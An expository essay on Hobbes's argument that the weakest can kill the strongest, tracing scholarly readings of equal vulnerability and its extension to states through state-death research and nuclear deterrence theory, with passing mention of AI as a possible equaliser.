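# Can AI Let the Weakest Kill the Strongest? Hobbes's Equal Vulnerability and Its Return

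## What did Hobbes mean by saying the weakest can kill the strongest?

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who argued that people need a government with absolute authority, because without one they would live in constant danger from each other. He made this argument first in *The Elements of Law* (finished in 1640), then in *De Cive* (1642) and most famously in *Leviathan* (1651). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he had lived through the political breakdown that ended in the English Civil War and wanted to find rational principles for a state that would not collapse from within.

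Hobbes claimed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, so strength alone makes nobody safe. The claim is a step in an argument that starts from the state of nature and ends with a sovereign. The state of nature is the condition of people, or of states, with no common power over them to enforce rules. Hobbes thought that people fall into it during a civil war and that kings are always in it towards one another. A sovereign is the person or body with final authority to make and enforce rules, and Hobbes calls the commonwealth under it Leviathan. Hobbes's claim about killing is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems might help individuals, groups or small states attack far stronger opponents.

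### Two ways for the weak to kill the strong

Hobbes opens chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by arguing that human beings are naturally equal. He grants that one man may be stronger or quicker of mind than another, but denies that the difference is large enough for anyone to claim a benefit that others cannot claim as well. As for bodily strength, he writes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". The weak man can use "secret machination", or he can form a "confederacy with others" whom the strong man also threatens.

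Secret machination means killing by plot or surprise. A strong man has to eat and sleep, and someone who would lose to him in a fight can wait until he does. As support, Hobbes notes that a man locks his doors when he goes to sleep, and at home locks his chests against his children and servants, although there are laws and officers to punish anyone who injures him. Kinch Hoekstra, a historian of political thought, uses a king as his example in "Hobbesian Equality", a chapter of Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013). The king commands battalions, but his footman may poison him and his chambermaid may stab him in his sleep.

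Confederacy means that several weak people combine. They would do so because they are "in the same danger", since a man strong enough to threaten one neighbour threatens the others too. Hoekstra reports that an early critic, William Lucy, complained in 1657 that by such reasoning a fly could compete with a man, because enough flies together can do anything. James Tyrrell objected in 1692 that the strong man can also find allies as strong and wise as himself, which will make the inequality greater than before. Hoekstra adds that if the weak need a group in order to kill the strong, the individuals are not equals at all. Tyrrell also replied that the strong may be cunning too, but this seems less damaging, since skill at plotting does little for a man while he is asleep.

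In the equality passages of his earlier books, Hobbes mentions neither route and relies on the weakness of the human body. In *The Elements of Law* he writes that "there needeth but little force to the taking away of a man's life". In *De Cive* he goes further and defines equals as people who can do equal things to one another, adding that "they who can do the greatest things, (namely kill) can doe equall things". Killing is the greatest of these things because a man's strength, wisdom and every other advantage perish with his body. Equality in this sense depends on what people can do to one another, so comparing their strength or learning will not show whether they are equals.

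Hobbes also argues in *Leviathan* for an equality of mind, partly on the humorous ground that every man is content with his own share of wisdom. Hoekstra finds this unconvincing because contentment is poor evidence of equal shares. Hobbes's argument about killing does not depend on equality of mind.

### Strength, lethal reach and vulnerability

Hobbes believed that people differ in strength. Hoekstra finds that he admits natural inequality in all four of the faculties into which he divides human nature (strength of body, experience, reason and passion). The comparison in *The Elements of Law* covers only "men of mature age", which leaves out children. François Peleau, a young French correspondent, objected in a 1656 letter that he could not see how people who are ill, insane, small or extremely timid were able to kill everyone else, and Hobbes answered him privately.

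Lethal reach is a narrower idea than strength. It is an actor's ability to kill a given target, however strong or weak the actor is in other respects. Hobbes's argument relies on equal vulnerability, the condition in which every actor is within the lethal reach of every other, so that no one is safe through strength. He does not claim that people have *equal* lethal reach, which would mean that any two people were equally likely to kill each other. The odds can be very uneven, so the phrase "equal vulnerability" is slightly misleading, because everyone is vulnerable but some may be much more vulnerable than others.

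Hoekstra uses an example to show why uneven odds may be enough. Alpha is much stronger than Gamma, so in a fight between them Alpha has a 1 in 10 chance of dying and Gamma has a 9 in 10 chance. But if the rest of the population resembles Gamma and Alpha has one such fight a day, he will probably be dead within about a week. If each fight carries a probability *p* of death, the probability of surviving *n* fights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so Alpha's chance of surviving seven days is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If his risk were 1 in 100 per fight, his chance of survival would fall to about the same level after about 70 fights. Even a small risk will kill the strongest man long before old age if he faces it often enough, though repetition makes no difference if the risk is zero.

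Hoekstra considers and rejects a stronger version of this argument, in which death is infinitely bad. A 10 per cent chance of death would then be exactly as bad as a 90 per cent chance, and Alpha and Gamma would be equals for every practical purpose. But people do not treat death as infinitely bad. They cross a busy road for sweeter fruit, and Hobbes himself thought that some prefer death to dishonour. The stronger version would also make each servant the equal of the sovereign inside a settled state. Hoekstra expects that Hobbes would have accepted this, since Hobbes thought a sovereign is the natural equal of his subjects and only human agreement raises him above them.

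### From equality to the sovereign

The rest of chapter 13 derives a state of war from equality. Hobbes argues that equal ability first produces an equal hope of getting what one wants. A man who could kill the owner of a field has some reason to hope for the field. If nobody could kill the owner, his neighbours would have no such hope for his land, although they could still fight each other for the rest. Hoekstra doubts that hope follows ability so closely. People often act as though they were equals when they are not, and he thinks this presumption does more to start the conflict than real equality does.

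Competition comes next, when two men become enemies because they want a thing they cannot both enjoy. Scarcity is the main cause of their conflict, and equality matters only because it means neither man has to give way in advance. In *De Cive* Hobbes writes that the strongest must have the disputed thing, but that only the sword can decide who is strongest.

Distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence", depends far more on equality. Anyone who plants or builds must expect others to join forces and take his goods, and perhaps his liberty or his life. A successful invader then faces the same danger from the next one, so winning brings no security. Everyone therefore has grounds to fear everyone else, including those who have so far done nothing. A person whom nobody could kill or overpower would have no such grounds, so Hobbes's argument would fail for him at this step.

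Hobbes argues that distrust makes it reasonable to strike first, which he calls anticipation. The most reasonable way for a man to protect himself is to master as many others as he can, until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". A man who was safe from all others from the beginning could attack only for gain or pleasure, but everyone else has to keep mastering others to become safe. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires, so even those who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot survive for long by defence alone. His argument holds even if few people enjoy conquest, as long as their neighbours cannot tell in advance who they are.

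People who can easily kill one another are unlikely to learn to cooperate, as Hoekstra (2007) explains in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, each of two parties does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Parties who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape this by cooperating at first and then copying what the other did. On Hoekstra's account, this is unlikely to work in the state of nature because trust can grow only if the first meetings carry little risk, and there a first meeting may be fatal. Killing the other party also lowers one's future risk and ensures that the two never meet again.

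The result is a war "of every man against every man". Hobbes defines war as a known readiness to fight while nobody has assurance of peace, so it need not involve continuous fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. Industry, trade and learning disappear because no one can count on keeping what he produces. In *De Cive*, Hobbes argues that victory cannot end this war because the parties are equal, and that it would be a miracle if even the strongest man lived to old age.

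The claim that victory brings no lasting security is open to doubt. Hoekstra points out that a man with better odds may win repeatedly and gain a reputation for power, which Hobbes himself regards as a form of power because it attracts people who want protection. The strong could thus become steadily less vulnerable. Hobbes's argument requires them to remain vulnerable enough, for long enough, to want a different arrangement.

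That arrangement is the sovereign. Fear of death inclines people to peace, and they can see by reason that each should give up his unlimited right to all things if the others will do the same. A promise is not enough. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes warns that whoever keeps his side of a bargain first, when no power can compel the other side, betrays himself. People therefore agree with each other to obey a common authority that can punish those who break their word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they owe it obedience only while it protects them.

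In this last step, equal vulnerability gives the *strongest* man a reason to want a common power over everyone, himself included. The weak would have reason to seek protection even if one man were invulnerable, and they could get it by submitting to him. But he would have no reason to give up anything in return, and Hobbes accepts that irresistible power would give him a right to rule.

### A fact, or something people must acknowledge?

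Scholars disagree about what kind of claim Hobbes is making when he calls people equal. In *De Cive* it seems to be a factual claim, since he concludes that all men are equal by nature and that the inequality we now see comes from civil law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats equality as one of several factual assumptions behind the state of nature. On this reading, people are similar enough that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the others.

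In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes instead concludes that men "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", which is advice about how to behave. He later made this advice one of his laws of nature, by which he means rules of reason that lead to peace. The ninth law, in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, requires every man to acknowledge others as his equals by nature, and Hobbes calls breaking it pride. The law holds even if nature has made people unequal, because people who think themselves equal will agree to peace only on equal terms.

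Hoekstra treats this law as the centre of the theory. On his reading, the important fact about people is that they refuse to live peacefully when treated unequally, whatever their real abilities. Hobbes asks them to acknowledge one another as equals because they will otherwise be inclined to destroy one another. This explains why Hobbes could assert equality so flatly while admitting so many inequalities. It also fits the Latin edition of *Leviathan*, where he dropped two flat statements that all men are equal and, in rewriting one of them, made clear that he was rejecting the idea of a natural ranking. But Hobbes still needs the factual claim, because he has to explain why the proud man's neighbours are dangerous to him, and he relies on their ability to kill to do so.

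A change in weapons would bear most directly on the factual reading, because whether one person can kill another depends on the attacker's tools and the target's protection. If a lone person acquires a weapon that works against a guarded ruler, the ruler becomes vulnerable like the strongest man in *De Cive*. If the ruler acquires a defence that nobody can get through, he loses that vulnerability. Hoekstra's reading is based on pride and resentment, which do not depend on weapons in the same way.

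Even so, Hoekstra's reading still depends on some facts about people's natural powers. He writes that the argument for a commonwealth works only in the absence of natural inequalities that are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest", and that all must be vulnerable to death at the hands of others. The inequalities would have to be manifest because a strong man who cannot be sure of winning has to act as though he might lose. If the strong are already vulnerable, giving the weak a better weapon increases the danger but doesn't change the duty of acknowledgement. The same weapon would give strong people who had been safe a new reason to deal with the weak on equal terms, because their own survival would now be at risk.

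## Why do critics say this is not true of states?

Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest was about individual people, but writers on international relations have often extended it to states, which also have no common power over them. The domestic analogy is the inference from what individuals need without a government to what states need without a world government. Roughly, if people who can kill each other stay at war until they set up a sovereign, states will stay at war until they set up one over themselves. Forsyth (1979), in *Thomas Hobbes and the external relations of states*, noted that students of international relations tend to come to Hobbes with this comparison in mind and ask how far it holds, whereas for political theorists, relations between states are on the fringe of his theory.

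The critics discussed here accept that states have no government above them, but argue that states differ from Hobbes's individuals because a state is harder to kill than a person and some states are much harder to kill than others.

### Hobbes's own qualification

Hobbes himself compared states with individuals. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he cites kings as evidence that people without a common power would be at war. Sovereigns, he writes, are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. But he limits the comparison. Because sovereigns "uphold thereby, the industry of their subjects", their posture of war does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

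Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, considers this an important qualification in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981). By anarchy he means the absence of a government over states. Sovereigns threaten each other, but they also keep order within their own borders, so their subjects can work and trade, and their lives need not be poor or short. Bull gives the example of total disarmament. Even if all states agreed to it, they would keep some forces for order at home, and those forces would soon matter in their dealings with each other. States would again be a danger to each other, but few people would give up their police to prevent that. Bull suggests that Hobbes perhaps thought the international anarchy worth accepting in return for order at home.

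This may explain why Hobbes never proposed a world sovereign. Bull adds that one of the main reasons individuals unite is to form a group large enough to resist outside attack, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. In *The Hobbesian situation*, a chapter of his 1979 book on international ethics, the political theorist Charles Beitz doubts that Hobbes's remark about the industry of subjects is accurate. Even if it is, he argues, it shows only that an agreement among states is less urgent than the agreement to set up a government. Hobbes's remark is a factual claim about how much war between states harms ordinary people, and a sufficiently destructive war would make it false.

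### States are harder to kill than people

Bull's first objection is that states are less vulnerable to attack than persons are. He takes one reason from Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher: a person has to sleep every day, often falls ill in body or mind, and is eventually overcome by old age, while a commonwealth can defend itself without depending on any one member. This is a good answer to killing by secret machination, since a state's guards can sleep in turns and replace one another when ill. A surprise attack on a state can still succeed, but the attacker has to overcome many people at once.

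Bull's other reasons come from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz held that war is always a succession of separate blows rather than a single instantaneous one, and that both sides can reconsider after each blow. He also held that the result of a war is never absolute, since a defeated state may recover. A person killed in a fight cannot recover, and Bull points out that the fear of such an ending drives Hobbes's whole system.

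Durability matters most for anticipation, Hobbes's case for striking first. A state that expects to survive a first blow can wait to find out whether its neighbour is hostile. The obstacle to cooperation that Hoekstra described, that a first meeting may be fatal, is also weaker for states because they can usually expect to meet again. Each can therefore take a small risk on the other and see what happens. States may still fight for land or out of pride, but they have less reason to attack early out of fear.

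Bull limits this objection to the period before nuclear weapons, which might deliver the single blow that Clausewitz thought impossible.

### Some states are harder to kill than others

Bull's second objection is that states are *unequally* vulnerable. Great powers are less vulnerable than small ones, and island powers have in some periods been less vulnerable than continental ones. Between the two world wars, people compared Canada to a "fireproof house", while Belgium and Holland stood in the front line. Bull calls this inequality a permanent feature of the modern state system and a basic condition of the order that has developed within it.

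This objection could hold even if the first one failed. Suppose somebody invents a weapon that can destroy any unprotected state in an afternoon. Most states would then be as mortal as people, and Spinoza and Clausewitz would be wrong about them. But if a few great powers could shield themselves, they would still lack the strong man's reason for accepting a common authority. The first objection could also hold without this one. If distance and size no longer gave any protection, all states might be equally exposed to attack without any of them being likely to die. Anyone who wants to revive the domestic analogy has to answer both objections, because either is enough to defeat it.

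Hobbes's argument does not depend on even odds. As Hoekstra's example of Alpha showed, a small risk is enough if it recurs. For the second objection to succeed, then, some states must be so safe that they can ignore the danger for as far ahead as they care to plan, and Bull cannot establish this just by showing that great powers are less vulnerable than small ones. Canada may have been that safe between the wars, but Belgium clearly was not, and many great powers with land frontiers probably fell somewhere between the two.

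The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* defends Hobbes against the charge of false equality in two ways. The first defence is that weak states can form alliances, just as a weak man may kill a strong one with the help of allies. This is true, but Tyrrell's objection applies here too, since a strong state can also find allies. The second and better defence is that Hobbes never intended a strict parallel between individuals and states. He asserted the equality of individuals to prove that life without a government is a constant threat to their existence, and a government removes most of that threat. This clears Hobbes of a mistake, but it does not support those who use his argument to show that states need a world government.

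### Would equality between states lead to war or to peace?

Beitz develops the criticism into a test. He lists four conditions that must hold if international relations are to resemble Hobbes's state of nature closely enough to produce a state of war:

- the actors are states;
- they have relatively equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest;
- each can run its internal affairs independently of the others;
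- none can rely on the others to keep rules of cooperation unless a superior power enforces them.

He argues that none of the four holds. Companies, international bodies and groups of officials influence what governments do, and economies depend on one another. States also comply with many rules voluntarily, for example in the postal union and in trade. He finds vast disparities in power between states.

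According to Beitz, the assumption of equal power supports Hobbes's argument in two ways. It prevents any one actor from conquering the rest and ending the state of nature by empire. It also makes the first steps towards peace too risky, since whoever takes them is exposed to the others. The first point requires only that no state can dominate all the rest, but the second requires something close to real equality. A strong state can take some risks for the sake of better rules without endangering itself, so Beitz thinks strong states may have a duty to do so. Hobbes's argument would excuse them only if they were as exposed as everyone else.

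Inequality may also make a common power harder to build. Beitz reports the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's suggestion that states, unlike persons, are too unequal in strength for coercive enforcement to work as it does within a country. Enough neighbours can overpower any individual, but a coalition of states cannot be sure of coercing a very strong offender, and the losses from trying might outweigh the benefit of the rule. The strongest states would therefore have little reason to submit to a common power, and the others might be unable to make them.

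These critics all assume that equality makes conflict worse. Jaede (2015) questions this in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*. He cites Mark Heller's 1980 article "The Use & Abuse of Hobbes" as an example of the usual view that Hobbes's claim about the weakest and the strongest fails between states because they differ in power. Jaede replies that some kind of equality between states might help to keep the peace. He calls it artificial equality because it comes from human organisation. States are roughly equal in this sense when they have similar numbers of subjects who obey their sovereigns to a similar degree.

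Jaede builds this argument from Hobbes's remarks on defence. Hobbes writes that a commonwealth has enough members when the enemy's advantage in numbers is too small to show in advance who would win a war. A third man may settle a fight against two, but one extra man makes no difference against an army of a hundred thousand, so neither side has a clear prospect of winning. In a late dialogue on English law, Hobbes adds that mutual fear may keep commonwealths quiet for a time, but that they will invade "upon every visible advantage", above all when one nation obeys its king and the other does not. He also compares war for gain to gambling, which leaves most players poorer. A sovereign who cannot see an advantage therefore has good reason not to invade.

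Bull reads Hobbes more pessimistically. On his reading, fear makes every state seek security through superior power, and since two rivals cannot both be superior, their conflict is real and unavoidable. Hobbes's texts partly support both readings. Hobbes says that states enlarge their dominions "upon all pretences of danger", and even in the passages that Jaede uses, peace lasts only until one side weakens.

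A further difficulty with Jaede's contrast is that he and Hobbes are comparing different things. Hobbes's individuals are equal in their ability to kill each other, whereas Jaede's states are equal in strength, so neither can be confident of beating the other. Two armies of the same size may deter each other for years because neither can destroy the other's state quickly. If each state could destroy the other by surprise, equal strength would no longer give the same protection, and an early attack might again look like the safer choice. Jaede's argument thus seems to depend on Bull's first objection, that states are durable.

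### Four ways to kill a state

It is usually obvious whether a person is dead. The National Interest points out that death is less clearly defined for a state, which can formally survive terrible destruction or cease to exist because its members gladly vote to merge with another state. "Killing the strongest" can therefore mean at least four things when the strongest is a state.

An attacker may kill the ruler. Hobbes's original claim applies directly to rulers, who sleep and eat like anyone else. Hobbes also expected enemies to target them. In *The Elements of Law*, he compares the sovereign to the head of a body, where an enemy most often aims his blow. But a state can outlive its ruler if its officials and soldiers will obey a successor, which is Spinoza's point about a defence that does not depend on any one member. The later discussion of drones covers how assassination affects states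 in practice.

An attacker may kill a large part of the population. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, Hobbes wrote that Cromwell subdued Ireland by killing or exterminating "a great part" of its people. But the number of deaths does not by itself determine whether a state survives. A government might keep its territory, its army and its seat in international bodies after losing a tenth of its citizens.

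An attacker can also temporarily stop a state from paying its soldiers, running its courts or policing its streets. Clausewitz regarded a defeat from which a state recovers as a passing evil. Temporary failure matters more in Hobbes's theory, because subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign protects them. A week without electricity would hardly end that duty. But if the police disappeared and people had to defend their own homes, they would be back in something like the state of nature for as long as that lasted, even if the same government later resumed control.

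Finally, an attacker may destroy the state as an independent power. Hobbes compares rebellion to a sickness of the commonwealth and foreign invasion to its violent death. In *Leviathan*, a commonwealth is dissolved when its enemies have won a final victory, its forces no longer hold the field and it can no longer protect its loyal subjects. Each subject may then protect himself as he sees fit, which usually means submitting to the conqueror. Jaede stresses that a state can die without its members being exterminated. A conqueror who wants to rule them has reason to spare them, and he becomes their sovereign by offering the protection that the old one no longer could.

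### How states have actually ended

In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal presents evidence on the fourth kind of killing. She reports that about half of the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, which is more than Bull's emphasis on the durability of states might suggest. If half of a group disappears over two centuries at a constant rate, each member has a risk of about 0.35 per cent, or 1 in 290, per year, and about one in five over a seventy-year lifetime. This is far below Alpha's risk of 1 in 10 per day, but a government that plans for generations could not treat it as zero.

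The rate was not constant. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how different conditions change the chance of an event over time. She found that violent state death, by conquest and occupation, virtually ceased after 1945. States have continued to end in other ways. A passage from her book, quoted in *what's the difference?* (2022), mentions voluntary unions, as in Germany and Yemen, and voluntary dissolutions, as in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. These now far outnumber violent deaths, though North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 was probably a violent death. The end of the Soviet Union, which had been among the world's strongest states, shows that great strength does not guarantee a state's survival, but no weaker enemy conquered it.

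Fazal also found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. She found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Lemke, in *How States Die*, defines statehood more broadly, which adds many more deaths, and finds no relation between a state's strength and whether it dies.

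These results support half of Bull's second objection. States are unequally vulnerable, and the danger to buffer states fits what he says about the front line. The results give less support to his claim that great powers are safer than small ones, although there have been so few great powers that averages over all states may reveal little about them. The results do not support the domestic analogy either, because they concern which states die, while Hobbes's claim also concerns who can kill them. A buffer state is in danger from the rivals on either side of it, whatever its own strength. Evidence for Hobbes would have to include weak states that conquered strong ones, and a weak link between power and survival does not show that any did.

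The decline since 1945 may also owe little to the durability that Spinoza and Clausewitz described. Fazal attributes it largely to a norm against conquest that the United States upheld, and her book warned that violent state death might become common again if American power or preferences changed. She returned to the subject after Russia invaded Ukraine, first in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) and then in *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025), which described the norm as crumbling but called the invasion an outlier because Russia tried to take a whole country. If she is right, many small states have been safe because stronger states refrained from attacking them or restrained others. Hobbes would not have called that security, because the small states have no power of their own to enforce this restraint.

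### States, or the people in them?

Both of Bull's objections compare the vulnerability of states with that of persons. But Hobbes valued states for the protection they give. Jaede notes that Hobbes regarded commonwealths as artefacts that people create to preserve themselves, and *Leviathan* defines the sovereign's office as "the procuration of the safety of the people". Hobbes included in safety both bare survival and the contentments that people gain by lawful work.

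The survival of a state is therefore a poor measure of what Hobbes cared about. Bull's first objection holds for a state that outlasts an attack, even if the attack kills a third of its citizens. And if a conqueror abolishes a state but governs its people well, they still have what Hobbes thought they needed. Beitz makes a similar point about the right of self-preservation. A state's claim to this right is most plausible when an enemy threatens the lives of its inhabitants. The claim is weaker when only territory is at stake, because people often survive a change of borders, and weaker still when the threat is only to a particular government. He proposes that anyone who applies Hobbes to international relations should treat the parties as persons who live in different countries.

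Bull's first objection still has some force on this view, because the durability of states also protects people. Guards who take turns sleeping protect the citizens behind them, and a war fought in separate blows gives the losing side time to surrender before most of its people are dead. But both the objection and Hobbes's own qualification depend on whether states can still keep attackers away from their people. A weapon that killed very large numbers of people would undermine that qualification even if it never destroyed a state.

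The second objection also changes. Even if a great power survives an attack on one of its cities, the attack could kill its citizens as surely as an attack on a small country would kill that country's citizens. Citizens of the great power may still be safer on average, because their state may have better defences and more of them may live far from any target. The difference in risk would depend on the weapon.

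However, the domestic analogy has a problem because it treats states as persons. In the state of nature, the man who fears death is the one who agrees to obey a sovereign, but between states the ruler decides, and the people most likely to die may have no say. A ruler who expects to survive a war might accept risks that his subjects would refuse. Jaede, following the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann, identifies one check on this in Hobbes's theory. If a state drew its population into wars of extermination, its subjects would no longer have a duty to obey it. Even a ruler whom no enemy can reach therefore has a reason to avoid such wars, since he would lose the obedience his power depends on.

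## Did nuclear weapons make weak states as dangerous as strong ones?

Bull argues that states are harder to kill than people, but he makes an exception for nuclear weapons. He asks whether a nuclear war could end the physical existence of a people along with their state, and whether the bomb might be a great equaliser, so that as it spread, states would face each other as individuals do in Hobbes's state of nature. Whether it would make states more equal depends on who can build it. If only great powers could, the inequality in Bull's second objection would grow, but if weak states could too, they would be able to destroy even the strongest states.

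### From the bomb to a world government

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons were bringing states closer to the natural equality of Hobbes's individuals. The major nuclear powers could already destroy one another, and if the weapons spread, more states would share this equality. States might then have the same motive as Hobbes's individuals to seek peace and accept a common power.

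Morton Kaplan, an American political scientist, had already named the end point of such a process in his 1957 book *System and Process in International Politics*. One of the book's six models of an international system is the "unit veto" system, in which every state can destroy every other. A state in this system cannot prevent its own destruction, but it can destroy any attacker, which gives it a veto over attacks. Size and wealth no longer protect any state, so the unit veto system is equal vulnerability applied to states.

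Some scientists and political thinkers had reached Hobbes's conclusion soon after 1945. Rolf (2013) traces the history of their argument in *Order and Justice on an International Scale?* Albert Einstein wanted a supranational organisation to have exclusive control of military power. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist in international relations, wrote that no nation state could protect its citizens against an all-out atomic attack, and that governments should hand their nuclear weapons to an agency with worldwide powers. If Morgenthau was right about protection, Hobbes's qualification about the industry of subjects no longer held.

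In *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka called this reasoning the Nuclear World Government Argument. It applies the domestic analogy to a nuclear-armed world and concludes that states need a world government. The analogy is still the doubtful step, because a state with a handful of bombs is like Hobbes's weak man only if those bombs can harm a great power about as badly as a knife can harm a sleeping king.

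### Gallois and the equalising atom

Pierre Gallois, a retired French air force general, counts the equalising power of the atom among the main features of the nuclear age in *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive* (Gallois, 1962). He begins with the destructive power of a single weapon. The Royal Air Force flew 21,000 bomber sorties against Cologne over four years, whereas one American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima. A large population used to mean a large army, but that advantage matters much less if a few aircraft or missiles can do the damage that once took thousands.

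Gallois did not expect defences to restore the old advantage. In the Second World War, German defenders shot down about 5 per cent of the British bombers in an average raid, which made the air war a slow contest of attrition. He supposed that 50 thermonuclear missiles would be enough to destroy a country the size of Germany. If a defence were ten times as effective as Germany's and stopped half of all missiles, the attacker would only have to launch 100.

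An attacker who wants to escape retaliation therefore has to destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched. Gallois estimates that the attacker would need 10 to 20 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of destroying one missile in a concrete silo. The victim can retaliate more easily with its surviving missiles, since one or two large warheads can burn down a city.

He compares a state with 100 missiles to one with 50. In an earlier war, a side with twice as many divisions would have had a good chance of winning. He estimates that the stronger state would now need 500 to 1,000 missiles to attack 50 silos, and that about five silos would still survive on average. If each silo has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. The stronger state is in much the same position as Alpha in Hoekstra's example.

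Missiles have become far more accurate since 1962, so these ratios no longer hold for silos. The argument now depends more on weapons an attacker cannot find, such as missiles in submarines, which Gallois also recommended. AI might make such weapons easier to find, a possibility covered in the later discussion of whether AI protects the strong.

Gallois thought the atom divided states into two classes rather than equalising them all. The territories of the nuclear powers were "sanctuaries", while the other states depended on the nuclear powers' goodwill or caution. He doubted that alliances could close this gap, because a government might risk annihilation for its own country but hardly for another. Christian Herter, the new American Secretary of State, had said much the same to a senator in 1959. If Gallois was right, weak states without the bomb could no longer rely on Hobbes's confederacy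 with others, and the bomb made them less equal to its owners than before.

### Proportional deterrence in numbers

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect punishment that outweighs the gain. Gallois calls deterrence absolute when a state can destroy an attacker's forces and almost all of its territory. Small states lack the means for this, but he argues that they need only proportional deterrence, which is the ability to threaten damage greater than the value of conquering them.

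Gallois's example is a Switzerland with a few nuclear weapons facing the Soviet Union. Suppose that a small country under attack destroys about twenty of the aggressor's large cities and the aggressor destroys the small country in return. By Gallois's rough figures, the great power loses 10 to 20 per cent of its strength and the small country loses 80 to 90 per cent. Gallois argues that this difference does not matter to a government deciding whether to attack, because the government compares its own losses with what it would gain, and Switzerland is not worth twenty cities. He adds that the Soviet Union would have to rebuild while the United States, which had stayed out of the war, moved further ahead.

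The attacker must also judge how likely the small state is to retaliate. If *V* is the value of the conquest, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *q* is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, an attack is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than *q* × *D*. Gallois gives no figure for the value of Switzerland, so suppose that conquering it would add 2 per cent to Soviet strength. If retaliation would reduce that strength by 10 per cent, the attack is not worthwhile when the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 5. If retaliation would reduce it by 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 1 in 10.

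The small state's threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would lead to that state's destruction. This is a general problem for deterrence. Vorobej (2010), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, discusses Gauthier's later work on the problem through an example with two nuclear-armed nations. Nation A announces that it will retaliate if nation B attacks, hoping to make B think retaliation more likely. But once B has attacked, A may have nothing to gain by firing, and B can foresee this. Gallois replies that a small state has no better option, because its army cannot stop a great power, and that a failed threat would be just as ruinous for the United States. The second reply shows only that large states have the same problem. The calculation above gives him a better answer, since a great power that is fairly confident Switzerland would surrender may still find the remaining risk too high.

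Kirkus Reviews reported that Gallois's book defines deterrence as the product of a state's weapons and its intention to use them, and objected that this would turn diplomacy into a permanent poker game. The objection seems fair, because a small state must keep its rival's estimate of *q* high and can do so only by appearing willing to commit suicide.

Proportional deterrence also fails when the prize is large. If a conquest were worth 15 per cent of the attacker's strength, retaliation that was certain to destroy 10 per cent would not prevent it. Gallois accepts this, and says the United States needs an enormous arsenal because the country is the main obstacle to Soviet domination of the world. A small state is safer partly because an attacker would gain so little by conquering it. It may be less safe if a great power fears it and wants to destroy it, because removing a threat can be worth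 much more than acquiring territory.

This is a weaker equality than the one Hobbes described. His weak man can kill the strong man and may hope to take his field afterwards. Gallois's small state can kill millions of people in a great power without destroying it, and cannot expect to gain by attacking first. Its weapons make it far more dangerous to an invader than to a neighbour that leaves it alone.

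### Why fear did not produce a world government

Bull answered his own questions in 1981, writing that the system of states was not yet a unit veto system and might never become one. Experience up to then suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons still left some states more vulnerable than others. The new danger had not pushed states towards a contract of world government either. Many people saw it as a new guarantee of peace, which made international anarchy more tolerable. Bull argued that the fear of death behind mutual deterrence had frozen the nuclear powers in their "posture of gladiators".

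Fear was supposed to drive people out of the state of nature, so this effect on states is puzzling. Rolf quotes an answer from the philosopher Marshall Cohen. Nuclear states are more like Hobbes's individuals because they can destroy each other's populations, but less like them because they can respond after being hit. Unlike a man stabbed in his sleep, a state whose cities are burning may still have submarines at sea with which to strike back. An attacker therefore cannot make itself safe by striking first, which removes most of the reason for anticipation.

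Rolf adds that a world government would have given the nuclear powers little extra security and taken away much of their sovereignty. *Addressing Humanity's Failure to Establish Existential Security* (2025) argues that nuclear powers resist disarmament, even where it would make them safer, because they have made the weapons part of their identity. This resembles Hobbes's account of pride. But a government that takes no pride in its weapons might still keep them if it doubts that its rivals would give up theirs.

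Some theorists concluded that more nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. According to E-International Relations, Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international politics, wrote in 1959 that even nuclear weapons did not prevent war, but later called nuclear deterrence the major cause of peace between great powers and saw a promising future with more nuclear states. The historian Campbell Craig, cited by Rolf, replies that deterrence will fail sooner or later and that the resulting war may kill hundreds of millions of people.

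The historical record cannot settle this disagreement. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in those 77 years none has used them against another. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent but poor evidence against a risk of 1 per cent, which would still be intolerable over several centuries.

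### Who has the bomb in 2026?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel (which does not officially admit having them) and North Korea. Gallois expected China to acquire them soon, followed by India, Sweden and perhaps Switzerland. China and India did, but Sweden and Switzerland gave up their plans. More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, so the world is still far from Kaplan's model.

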